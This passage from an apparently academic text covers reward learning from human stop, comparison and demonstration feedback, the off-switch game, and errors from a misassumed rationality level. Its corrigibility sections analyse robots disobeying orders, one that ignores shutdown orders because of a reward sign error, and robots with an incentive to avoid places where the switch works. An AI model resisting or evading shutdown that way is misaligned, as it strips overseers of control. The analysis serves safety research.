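In the simulations of Baur and colleagues, the person doesn't need to see the plan. They react to what the robot has done so far, and their patience runs out as its bad decisions add up. Let $\Delta_t=V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ be the shortfall of the robot's action at step $t$. As in the shortfall model of comparisons, this assumes that the person can tell how well the robot could have done. The *hazard*, the probability of a stop at step $\tau$ if none has happened yet, is

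$$h(\tau)=1-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\rho^{\tau-t}\Delta_t\Big),$$

and the probability that the stop comes at exactly step $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau\mid r)=h(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how unforgiving the person is, and $\rho$ sets how slowly they forget earlier mistakes. Neither is a rationality level. A person with $\lambda=0$ never stops the robot, whereas a person with $\beta=0$ stops it at random.

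Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and the person forgets nothing ($\rho=1$). If the penalty is 6, the robot's first step onto the short path has a shortfall of 2, and the person has an 18% chance of stopping the robot at each step after that. If the penalty is 1, the short path is the best plan, so the shortfall stays at 0 and a stop is impossible under the model. A single stop therefore rules out the low penalty, even if someone only brushed against the button. A designer can fix this by adding a small constant chance of an accidental press. If that chance is 1% per step, a stop after the third step raises the probability of the high penalty to 93% instead of 100%.

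### Late stops and silence

People take time to notice a problem and reach for the switch. The table gives the probability of the high penalty under each model after a timely stop, a stop one step later, when the vase has just broken, and no stop. The hazard model here has no accidental presses.

| Model | Stop after step 3 | Stop after step 4 | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or carry on, one choice after step 3 or 4 | 99% | 50% | 47% if the choice came after step 3 |
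| Choice of stopping time | 97% | 16% | 16% |
| Hazard, $\lambda=0.1$, $\rho=1$ | 100% | 100% | 12% |

In the first model, a late stop carries no information about the penalty because the vase is broken whether the robot halts or continues. The second model does worse because it assumes that the person deliberately chose to stop the robot after the breakage, so the robot lowers its estimate of the penalty exactly as it would if they had let it finish. The hazard model handles the delay well if $\rho$ is large enough that the shortfall from the first step still counts. With the value of 0.1 that Baur and colleagues use in their simulations, the shortfall of 2 shrinks to 0.002 by the fourth step, and the robot would attribute the stop to more recent actions. For the other two models, a designer who knows roughly how long people take to react can move each recorded stop back by that amount,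 or average over several possible delays.

The models also differ in what the robot infers when the person doesn't switch it off. The halt-or-continue model has to specify how often the person chooses. If they choose once, just before the vase breaks, letting the robot continue hardly changes its inference. If they choose before each of the first four steps, letting it continue lowers the probability of the high penalty to 8%. A robot that counted a new choice at every tick of a fast control loop would soon become certain that the person didn't mind, even though they had made no more decisions.

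Baur and colleagues treat a clip that ends without a stop as *right-censored*, a term from survival analysis. The robot knows only that any stop would have come later, so the likelihood is the product of $1-h(t)$ over all the steps in the clip. How much the robot learns from this depends on the person's memory as well as their patience. In the vase example, the absence of a stop lowers the probability of the high penalty to 12% if the person forgets nothing, but only to 44% if $\rho=0.1$.

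None of the three models includes a person who looks away. A simple repair is to suppose that they are watching with probability $a$:

$$P(\text{no stop}\mid r)=(1-a)+a\,P(\text{no stop}\mid r,\text{watching}).$$

With $a=0.5$, silence in the stopping-time model lowers the probability of the high penalty to 38% instead of 16%. A stop is as informative as before, because only someone who was watching could have pressed the switch, so the factor $a$ cancels. Lowering $\beta$ can't reproduce this, because it weakens the evidence from stops as well as from silence. This correction assumes that attention is unrelated to the penalty. If people watch more closely when there are valuable things to break, their attention is also evidence about the penalty.

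Research on *interventions*, in which a person takes over the controls instead of just stopping the robot, shows that these problems matter in practice. *MILE* (2025) describes two earlier methods that train the robot to copy its own actions whenever nobody intervenes, in effect treating the lack of intervention as approval. *MILE* instead models when people intervene. According to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a method that learns only to avoid interventions performs well when they are highly informative and gets worse as they become less so. Assuming the wrong level of patience can also reduce performance. When Baur and colleagues simulated a person far more tolerant than the robot assumed, the score for learning from stops alone fell from 84 to 29 in one grid world, where 100 is near-optimal and 0 is random behaviour.

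People also intervene for reasons other than harm. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their own actions were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. If people use an off switch in the same way, a robot learning a penalty may interpret a stop as a sign of harm when the person was only tired of waiting. Lowering the task reward for delay would at least give the robot another possible explanation for the stop.

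### Why a robot might leave its off switch alone

So far, the robot has been unable to prevent the stop it learns from. A robot that plans ahead might realize that a working switch could keep it from its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a robot would have a reason to leave the switch working.

In their game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$. The person knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. The robot has three moves. It can act at once and bypass the person, for a payoff of $U$. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can *defer*, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the switch. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of value $U$, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two moves is

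$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}.$$

A person who never errs allows the action exactly when it is good. Deferring to them is therefore never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A press of the off switch then prevents an action that would have done harm. The same reasoning shows why free information never hurts a decision-maker. The advantage disappears if shutdowns are unrelated to $U$, as when lightning cuts the power. Deferring to lightning gives a weighted average of the payoffs of acting and switching off, so it can't beat the better of the two.

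Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $6-4=2$ on average. Let $p$ be the chance that the person judges correctly, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead with probability $p$ and a bad one with probability $1-p$:

$$0.6\cdot p\cdot 10-0.4\cdot(1-p)\cdot 10=10p-4.$$

Deferring is worth 6 if the person is never wrong and 1 if the person decides by tossing a coin. It beats acting only if $p$ is above 0.6, which is also the robot's own chance of being right if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot has reason to defer only to someone more likely to be right than it is. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would have reason to defer only to a person who was right more than 95% of the time.

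This explains why both uncertainty and assumed rationality matter. When the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the person follows the Boltzmann model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of deferring is

$$\sigma^2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}),$$

where a correction is a decision by the person that overrules the robot's best guess. (Their $\beta$ measures noise, so it is the inverse of the rationality level used here.) The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. The first is what it gains because they depend on $U$, and it vanishes when the robot is certain or when $\beta=0$. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion under several other models of human error: if the person is not fully rational, the robot must be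 uncertain to have any reason to keep the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think that a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The Boltzmann model would describe that child poorly, because it assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, which isn't true of a toddler. In the example with stakes of 10, the model gives $p>0.6$ for any $\beta$ above 0.04. They also warn against making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which strengthens its reason to defer but lowers the value it can provide.

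The single number $p$ hides a difference between two kinds of error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the person's accuracy to depend on whether the action is good or bad. (Their main formula has a misprint in the value of deferring, but the proof gives the right version.) It follows that deferring beats acting when

$$P(\text{bad})\times P(\text{stop}\mid\text{bad})\times\text{average harm} \;>\; P(\text{good})\times P(\text{stop}\mid\text{good})\times\text{average benefit}.$$

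If an inattentive person never stops a good action and catches only 10% of bad ones, deferring to them is worth 2.4, still more than the 2 from acting at once. Inattention leaves the robot with little protection but gives it no reason to disable the switch, whereas needless stops do give it a reason. *Human Control* (2023) therefore includes the absence of needless shutdown requests among its conditions for guaranteeing that this kind of robot shuts down when it should.

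### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot decides whether to defer using the $p$ it assumes, which may differ from the true $p$. If the person is right 90% of the time but the robot assumes 55%, it acts at once and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have given it 5. If the person is right 55% of the time but the robot assumes 90%, it defers and gets 1.5 instead of 2. Underestimating the person is the worse mistake in this example. A designer who chooses a low $\beta$ so that the robot doesn't read too much into human mistakes also gives it less reason to wait for human approval.

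Averaging over several models of the person can help. The value of deferring is linear in $p$, so a robot that thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.9 should use the mean, 0.725. Deferring is then worth 3.25, so the robot waits.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns the reward from orders it receives over many rounds. If its model is right and the person sometimes errs, the robot can do better than one that obeys every order. It disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. If its model is wrong, disobeying becomes dangerous. A robot that plans with its posterior mean can act differently if it assumes the wrong $\beta$. For a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood reward, the assumed $\beta$ doesn't change how it acts in the paper's setting, because the learned weights are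 free to rescale. It would matter in the vase example, because the step cost fixes the scale.

Missing features are a more serious problem. A robot whose reward has no term for vases treats an order to take a detour around one as a mistake. In the simulations of Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. The researchers therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

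They also propose a test of whether the robot has the right features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted 10 orders in their experiment. For each order, it checks whether the maximum-likelihood reward fitted to that order alone would have led it to take the same action. With the right features, the answer should almost always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps obeying after the initial period. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

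Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such checks can't be relied on, because the error may be in the part of the robot that does the checking. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework that includes the off-switch game. Suppose a programming error makes the robot confuse a good action with a bad one. The person's choices then always appear to match the robot's predictions, so the robot passes the check and repeatedly takes the bad action.

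Carey's main example is a sign error. An action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, but one robot in ten has a reward function that turns the −50 into +54. In the 5% of cases where the action is harmful and the robot has the error, it ignores the order to shut down and loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which outweighs everything the person could gain in the others. If the robot must obey a shutdown order regardless of its reward estimate, the person can get an average of 0.9. Even then, a faulty robot has a reason to avoid places where the switch works, and giving it extra reward to make it indifferent to shutdown fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit. Carey recommends a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, and a design that gives the robot no incentive to remove that module.

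*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It gives shutdown a separate reward term with strict priority over the task, so no expected gain on the task can outweigh it.

A contributor to the discussion of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* defends the uncertainty approach by arguing that Carey's objection applies to badly specified robots, and that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. The contributor adds that a robot that asks only when it is uncertain may be more useful than one that seeks approval before every minor action. But the post shows that deference can fail even when the robot's model has no errors. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the person rejects the first proposal by pressing the switch, the robot gains by staying on to propose something else. Giving the person a separate "wait" button solves this case, because pressing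 the off switch then means that no other action is worth trying.

Private information also changes what a stop means. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who knows which version of an operating system they have, and a robot that knows which version a piece of code fits. A person with the old version can't see the code and sensibly refuses to run it, because it might be new code, which would crash the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the robot always asks, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So a robot can have reason to act without asking even a perfectly rational person. A robot learning from a stop should take into account what the person could see when they pressed the switch.

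*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a robot may not value learning at all, or may doubt that the person's decision will reveal their real preferences. A safer design makes the switch work whatever the robot has inferred, and uses the stop likelihoods only afterwards, to update the penalty. A wrong $\beta$ can then still distort what the robot learns from the stop, but it can't by itself determine whether the robot switches off.

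## How a wrong rationality level distorts the penalty

To learn from a person's choices, a robot has to assume a rationality level $\hat\beta$, which can differ from the person's true $\beta$. After a few choices, a wrong $\hat\beta$ makes the robot too sure or too unsure of the penalty. After many choices, it can make the robot's estimate of the penalty too large or too small. If the robot learns several penalties from different kinds of feedback, their proportions can also be wrong.

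### One slip by someone who minds the vase

Suppose the true penalty is 10, the detour adds 4 steps, and the robot initially considers penalties of 10 and 0 equally likely. The person first takes the short path by mistake. Afterwards they take the detour, as they normally would. The table shows how the probability that the robot assigns to the true penalty changes.

| Assumed $\hat\beta$ | P(short path) if $w=10$ | P(short path) if $w=0$ | After the slip | After one detour | After two detours |
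|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 37% | 49% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.98 | 0.25% | 12% | 89% |

Right after the slip, both robots would take the short path, because their mean penalties (3.7 for the first and 0.03 for the second) are below 4. The first robot stops choosing the short path after seeing one detour. The second needs to see two, and if it has to act after only one, it breaks the vase, for a regret of 6.

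The inference in the second row is sound if the person's rationality level is 1. At that level, someone who minds the vase takes the short path by mistake about once in 400 choices, so a person who takes it almost certainly doesn't mind the vase. At a level of 0.1, the mistake happens 35% of the time, and the second robot is badly overconfident.

More data usually corrects the robot's estimate of the penalty, but not always. At a true level of 0.05, the person takes the detour only 57% of the time. A robot that assumes $\hat\beta=1$ predicts a rate of 99.8% if the penalty is 10 and 1.8% if it is 0. Under that assumption, the likelihoods favour the higher penalty only if the person takes the detour at least 60% of the time, so with enough choices the robot wrongly becomes certain that the penalty is 0. For a robot that assumes 0.1, which is also too high, the threshold is only 52%, so it ends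 up with the right answer.

One safeguard is to assume that the person sometimes chooses completely at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a version in which people follow the Boltzmann model in 90% of cases. Under this assumption, the true penalty has a probability of 5% after the slip at $\hat\beta=1$, instead of 0.25%, and one detour is enough to change the robot's route.

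### Three propositions about the assumed level

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating $\beta$ is dangerous. Write $c_h$ for the option the person chose, $r(c)$ for the reward of an option after grounding, and $r^*$ for the true reward function. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the term for $c_h$ gives

$$P(c_h\mid r,\hat\beta)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq c_h}\exp\big(\hat\beta\,(r(c)-r(c_h))\big)}.$$

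The proposition that bears most directly on the slip is their third. If the person chose $c_h$ when some option $c^*$ was better, then

$$P(c_h\mid r^*,\hat\beta)\le\exp\big(-\hat\beta\,(r^*(c^*)-r^*(c_h))\big).$$

The proof keeps only the $c^*$ term in the denominator, which can only make the fraction larger. The likelihood of the true reward after a mistake is therefore at most $\exp(-\hat\beta \times \text{size of the mistake})$. In the slip example, the mistake has size 6, so the bound is 55% at $\hat\beta=0.1$ and 0.25% at $\hat\beta=1$.

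The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as $\hat\beta$ rises, meaning that the entropy of its posterior falls. At $\hat\beta=0$, every option is equally likely to be chosen under every reward, so the posterior equals the prior, which has the highest possible entropy if it is uniform. As $\hat\beta$ goes to infinity, the probability of choosing $c_h$ goes to zero under any reward that ranks another option higher, and so does the posterior probability of that reward. Rewards under which $c_h$ is the single best option keep their relative prior weights.

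This proof compares the two extremes of $\hat\beta$, and confidence may not rise steadily between them. Suppose the candidate penalties are 6 and 20 and the person takes the 4-step detour once. The probability of the higher penalty rises from 50% at $\hat\beta=0$ to about 62% near $\hat\beta=0.2$, then falls back toward 50% as $\hat\beta$ increases further, because both penalties justify the detour. The proposition matters most when the person makes a mistake, because a high $\hat\beta$ then rules out the true reward along with others.

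The first proposition is false in general. It states that if the person always picks the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at every finite $\hat\beta$, and it is meant to show that a low $\hat\beta$ does no harm when the person makes no mistakes. The published proof requires $r^*$ to make the choice $c_h$ at least as probable as any other reward function does, but we know only that $c_h$ has the highest reward of all the options under $r^*$. For example, if the true penalty is 6 and the person correctly takes the 4-step detour, then at $\hat\beta=1$ that choice has a probability of 88% under the true penalty and 99.8% under a penalty of 10, so the larger penalty fits better.

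A weaker claim does hold for comparisons between two options, which is that one correct answer can at most halve the odds of the true reward against any rival, while one mistake can cut them by any factor if $\hat\beta$ is high enough. A correct answer has this limit because no term in the sum exceeds 1 when the choice is optimal, so the true reward gives the choice a probability of at least one half, and no rival can give it more than 1. This supports the warning against overestimation when there is only a little data.

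But the halving can repeat. Suppose the penalty is again either 6 or 20, the true one is 6, and a person who makes no mistakes takes the 4-step detour ten times. At $\hat\beta=0.1$, the robot becomes 98% sure of the higher penalty, because it would expect more mistakes if the penalty were 6. It would then take a 15-step detour to avoid a vase with a true penalty of 6, for a regret of 9.

### When a wrong level rescales the reward

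The robot judges the size of a penalty partly from how often the person errs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons with Boltzmann noise at a known $\beta$ reveal how large the rewards are, whereas comparisons without noise reveal only their order. If a person who never errs takes a 4-step detour, the robot learns only that the penalty is at least 4. If a person at $\beta=1$ takes it 88% of the time, the robot can infer that the penalty is 6. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. A person at $\beta=0.5$ with a penalty of 8 also takes the detour 88% of the time, so a robot that assumes $\beta=1$ would wrongly infer a penalty of 6.

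With unlimited data of one type, the robot finds a reward $\hat r$ that reproduces the observed choice rates. If nothing else fixes the scale, this requires

$$\hat\beta\,\hat r=\beta\,r^*,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat r=\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\,r^*.$$

The same algebra appears in economists' models of transport choice. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, writes that choice data identify only the products of the scale and the weights, so researchers commonly set the scale to 1. Hess and Train (2017) explain that people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model get smaller estimated coefficients. In reward learning, a robot that overestimates $\beta$ mistakes noise in a person's choices for weak preferences.

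This is harmless if the robot learns the whole reward, because rescaling doesn't change which plan is best. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result for Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. With unlimited data, a robot that assumes the wrong finite, positive $\beta$ still learns a reward that ranks all policies (rules for choosing actions) correctly for that environment. The guarantee covers only errors in $\beta$, so a wrong discount rate or a wrong model of how actions change the world can alter the ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result about $\beta$, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) also relies on it.

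The guarantee doesn't extend to the extreme case of overestimation, in which the robot assumes that the person never errs. Skalse and Abate show that this model isn't robust to any misspecification.

A robot that learns only a penalty generally loses the guarantee too, because the step cost fixes the reward's scale, so an error in the rationality level distorts the estimated penalty. EPFL's software documentation *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification* describes the same situation in transport models. If the modeller fixes the coefficient on cost at −1, the other coefficients become amounts that people would pay, and the modeller has to estimate the scale.

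What the robot ends up learning depends on the choices it saw. If the safe route was $d$ steps longer, the choice rate fixes $\beta(w-d)$, and the learned penalty is

$$\hat w=d+\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}(w-d).$$

If the routes are equally long and differ only in the harm, $d=0$ and the whole penalty is multiplied by $\beta/\hat\beta$. The table shows both cases for a true penalty of 6 and a true $\beta$ of 1.

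| Assumed $\hat\beta$ | Penalty learned from choices about a 4-step detour | Penalty learned from choices between equally long routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

In the middle column, the penalty never drops below 4, so a robot that stays in the room where it watched the person always takes the right route. In another room, however, a robot with $\hat\beta=10$ refuses a 5-step detour, for a regret of 1. In the last column, the robot can go wrong even in the original room. At $\hat\beta=2$, it estimates that the vase is worth 3 and breaks it rather than take the 4-step detour.

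The designer can reduce this error by choosing which paths the person compares. The person is equally likely to choose either path when the detour lowers the reward as much as breaking the vase does. The designer can therefore find the penalty from the detour length at which the person starts to prefer the short path, without knowing $\beta$. If the true penalty is 6 and the robot sees equally many choices about detours of 4 and 8 steps, the errors cancel and the learned penalty is 6 at every finite, positive $\hat\beta$. Detours of different lengths also make it possible to fit $\beta$.

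### When two feedback types put penalties out of proportion

A robot that learns about different harms from different feedback types can misjudge how bad they are relative to each other. Suppose breaking the vase is worth 8 and dirtying a carpet is worth 2. The robot learns about the vase from demonstrations, which the person gives at $\beta=0.5$, and about the carpet from comparisons, which they answer at $\beta=2$. In both cases the person chooses between two options that differ only in the harm. The products are then

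$$0.5\times 8=4\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\times 2=4,$$

so the person spares the vase 98% of the time and the carpet 98% of the time. A robot that assumes $\hat\beta=1$ for both types learns two penalties of 4.

The robot must now choose between breaking the vase and taking a route that is one step longer and crosses the carpet. It calculates a loss of 4 for the first and 5 for the second, so it breaks the vase. The true losses are 8 and 3, so its regret is 5.

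No other shared value would help, because any single $\hat\beta$ makes both penalties equal to $4/\hat\beta$. The result of Skalse and Abate doesn't apply here, because it concerns one wrong scale for the whole reward, and this robot has applied a different wrong scale to each part. With the correct rationality level for each feedback type, the robot recovers both penalties, $4/0.5 = 8$ and $4/2 = 2$.

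The example depends on the options differing only in harm. If the route that spares the vase is 4 steps longer and the one that spares the carpet is 1 step longer, the same calculation at $\hat\beta=1$ gives penalties of 6 and 3. The true ratio is 4, and the learned ratio is 2 instead of 1 because the fixed step cost partly determines each penalty.

### How much harm the error did in simulation

Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong $\hat\beta$ on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. Each of the four colours had its own reward, and moves went wrong 10% of the time. The simulated people were truly Boltzmann-rational, with varying $\beta$. The robot considered 1,000 candidate rewards, each scaled so that the squares of its four colour rewards added up to 1. It received five demonstrations, five comparisons or five stops, then planned with its posterior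 mean.

The researchers compared three robots. One always used $\hat\beta=1$, one used a value fitted beforehand to feedback on known rewards, and one used the true value. They scaled regret so that 0 meant optimal behaviour under the true reward and 1 meant doing no better than random behaviour. The robot with the fitted value did about as well as the one with the true value. The robot with $\hat\beta=1$ did much worse than the others when people were noisier than that value implies, but about as well when people were more reliable. This pattern held for all three types of feedback.

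All three robots interpreted the same kind of noisy feedback, so the comparison isolates the harm from assuming the wrong $\beta$. Based on these results and the three propositions, Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate $\beta$ accurately to err on the side of underestimating it.

A test by Baur and colleagues is harder to interpret because it combined a wrong $\hat\beta$ with noisier feedback. They overestimated $\beta$ by a factor of 500 for comparisons and 100 for demonstrations, and the scores for learning from either type alone fell sharply. In one grid world, the score fell from 95 to 10 for demonstrations and from 80 to 20 for comparisons. However, the higher scores come from much cleaner feedback. The noisy comparisons had a true $\beta$ of 0.01, at which a difference of 1 in average reward per step moves the choice probability only from 50% to 50.25%, so even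 a robot with the right $\hat\beta$ would have learned little from them.

Jeon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a related parameter. In their simulation, a person can either correct the robot or switch it off, and a separate rationality level describes how well they choose between the two. Assuming that the person chose sensibly led to high regret when they actually chose at random. When the person's level was moderate or high, a wrong assumption about it hardly changed the robot's beliefs.

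The true rationality level did not always give the lowest regret in that experiment, which may be partly due to how regret was measured. The measure averages regret over all the rewards in the posterior, as if the robot drew one at random and acted on it. Such a robot can benefit from an overconfident posterior because it draws unlikely rewards less often. A robot that plans with its posterior mean gets no such benefit, on average over the prior, if the rest of its model is right.

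### Is it safer to err low?

The grid results support erring toward a low $\beta$ when a robot learns its whole reward from a few pieces of feedback, but they are weaker evidence for doing so when it learns a penalty. Ghosal and colleagues also measured the squared error in the four colour rewards, and underestimating $\beta$ increased that error even though regret barely rose.

They attribute the difference to constant shifts, which can change every reward without changing behaviour. Averaging is another likely cause. At a low $\hat\beta$, many candidate reward vectors stay plausible, and their mean is short because they point in different directions. If the mean points the right way but has only a fifth of the right length, it still produces the right route when only the colour rewards matter, but its squared error is 0.64. At $\hat\beta=0$, the mean of a uniform prior over all directions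 is zero, which gives a squared error of 1.

These errors matter when the robot must weigh the learned reward against something fixed, such as a set penalty for each step. The grid experiment couldn't show this because every reward in it was learned. The candidate rewards also all had the same length, so none was a scaled-up copy of another.

In the vase example, underestimating $\beta$ can cause more regret than overestimating it. Suppose the robot has seen unlimited choices between equally long routes. If it overestimates $\beta$ by a factor $k$, it learns a penalty of $w/k$ and breaks the vase whenever the detour is between $w/k$ and $w$ steps long. Its regret is at most $w(1-1/k)$. If it underestimates $\beta$ by the same factor, it learns a penalty of $kw$ and takes detours that aren't worth it, with a regret of up to $w(k-1)$. With a penalty of 6 and a factor of 2, the maximum regret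 is 3 from overestimating and 6 from underestimating. If detours of every length are equally common, the total regret from underestimating is $k^2$ times as large, which is four times here.

The robot that assumes too high a rationality level breaks vases, and the one that assumes too low a level wastes steps. Wasting steps may be the better failure if the designer suspects that the harm is irreversible or worse than people's choices suggest. But the designer could apply that judgement about the harm openly, by raising the penalty after learning, instead of hiding it in the rationality level.

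With little data, setting the rationality level too low has the opposite effect, because the robot stays close to its prior. The robot from the first section assigns equal probability to penalties of 6 and 1 and starts out on the short path. At $\hat\beta=1$ it switches to the 4-step detour after seeing the person take it once, at 0.1 after seeing it twice, and at 0.01 after seeing it 17 times. A low level is therefore cautious only if the prior is cautious, so a designer who errs low should give the robot a prior mean penalty high enough that it avoids the harm until it has evidence that people don't mind.

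A closer match to human behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that tiny errors in a model of the person can in the worst case cause very large errors in the learned reward. Their worst case changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the robot happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice. Under a condition on how the likelihood curves, they obtain a more reassuring bound:

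$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ are the true and learned reward weights, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones, and $c$ is smaller when the likelihood is flatter.

The constant $c$ matters when comparing a low $\hat\beta$ with a high one. For a penalty of 6, a 4-step detour and a true $\beta$ of 1, the divergence is 0.07 if the robot assumes 0.5 and 0.13 if it assumes 2. The lower value models the person better by that measure, but it leads to a learned penalty of 8, an error of 2, while the higher value gives 5, an error of 1. At a low $\hat\beta$, the predicted choices change little as the penalty changes, so the robot has to move the penalty a long way to match the observed rate.

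A designer who doesn't know $\beta$ can run the learner at several plausible values and compare the resulting routes in the rooms where the robot will work. If the routes are the same, the uncertainty about $\beta$ doesn't affect the robot's behaviour there. If they differ, the designer needs a better estimate of $\beta$, or choices that bound the penalty from both above and below.

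## Estimating the rationality level of each kind of feedback

The most direct way to measure how reliably someone acts on a reward function is to give them one, ask them to act on it, and see how far they fall short of acting optimally. Ghosal and colleagues call this calibration.

1. Pick a few reward functions on the same scale as the one the robot will learn. In the vase example, each step costs 1, and the designer might announce that a broken vase costs 6.
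2. Show the person one of these rewards and let them practise.
3. Collect each type of feedback under that reward, with the interface, choice sets and groundings that the robot will use later.
4. For each type separately, find the $\beta$ that makes the person's choices most probable.
5. Keep those values fixed while the robot learns the unknown reward from new feedback.

The fourth step solves

$$\hat\beta=\arg\max_\beta\sum_i\Big[\beta\,r'(c_i)-\log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i}\exp(\beta\,r'(c))\Big],$$

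where $r'$ is the known reward, $c_i$ is the person's $i$-th choice and $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set they chose from. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the fitted $\beta$, the model expects exactly as much reward as the person actually earned. The fit therefore converts an average shortfall into a rationality level, as the maximum-entropy derivation did. The function has one unknown and one peak, so a simple search finds the answer. Demonstrations in a world with chance need more work, because the soft Q-values also depend on $\beta$ and the designer has to recompute them for each candidate value.

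Suppose the designer announces a penalty of 6 and the person takes the 4-step detour in 8 of 10 trials. The detour is better by 2, so $2\hat\beta=\ln(0.8/0.2)$ and $\hat\beta=0.69$. Ten choices give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.40. If the person took the detour all ten times, the estimate would be infinite. Perfect scores are common in small samples, since someone who gets 95% of questions right has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Adding half a choice to each count, a standard correction, would make the estimate 1.5. A prior over $\beta$ would also keep it finite.

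Very easy and very hard calibration questions provide little information about $\beta$, because nearly everyone gets the easy ones right and guesses at the hard ones. For comparisons, the estimate is most precise when the person gets about 92% of the questions right. Its standard error is then about $1.5\beta/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, which is 34% of $\beta$ for 20 comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people and estimated $\beta$ from five pieces of feedback on each of four random reward functions. They report mean errors in $\beta$ of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. These figures are hard to interpret because they don't give the true values of $\beta$ or say whether the errors are absolute or relative. If the true $\beta$ were 1, 20 comparisons should leave a mean error of at least about 0.27, so the reported 0.06 probably reflects low values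 of $\beta$, more data or a different scale. The simulated people also followed the Boltzmann model exactly, which real people may not.

### A calibration study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues then tried calibration on seven people, aged 21 to 58, using the same kind of coloured grid as in their simulations. The screen showed the reward for each colour, and people knew that reaching the goal within 25 steps earned a bonus of 250. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions.

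The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose. People steered with the arrow keys while the game advanced six steps a second, and if they pressed nothing, their marker kept sliding in its last direction. The comparisons were easy because people saw the traces of two finished routes, with a count of the steps spent on each colour, and could take as long as they liked.

To test the fitted levels, the researchers held out one reward function at a time. They fitted $\beta$ to the feedback on the other four, used that $\beta$ to infer the held-out reward from its own feedback, and compared the result with that of assuming $\beta=1$. Seven people and five rewards gave 35 trials. Fitting improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The evidence that fitting helped was strongest (p = 0.0001)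 when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The published error bars treat the 35 trials as independent, although each person contributed five of them. If the significance tests did the same, they overstate the evidence. Everyone gave all 25 demonstrations before their first comparison, so practice may have helped with the comparisons. No participant gave stops. The researchers also built the difference in difficulty into the interface, so the results don't show how much noisier demonstrations are on a real robot. Finally, $\beta=1$ has no special status as a default, and a default closer to the true level would have done better against the fitted one.

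### Can people adopt a reward they are given?

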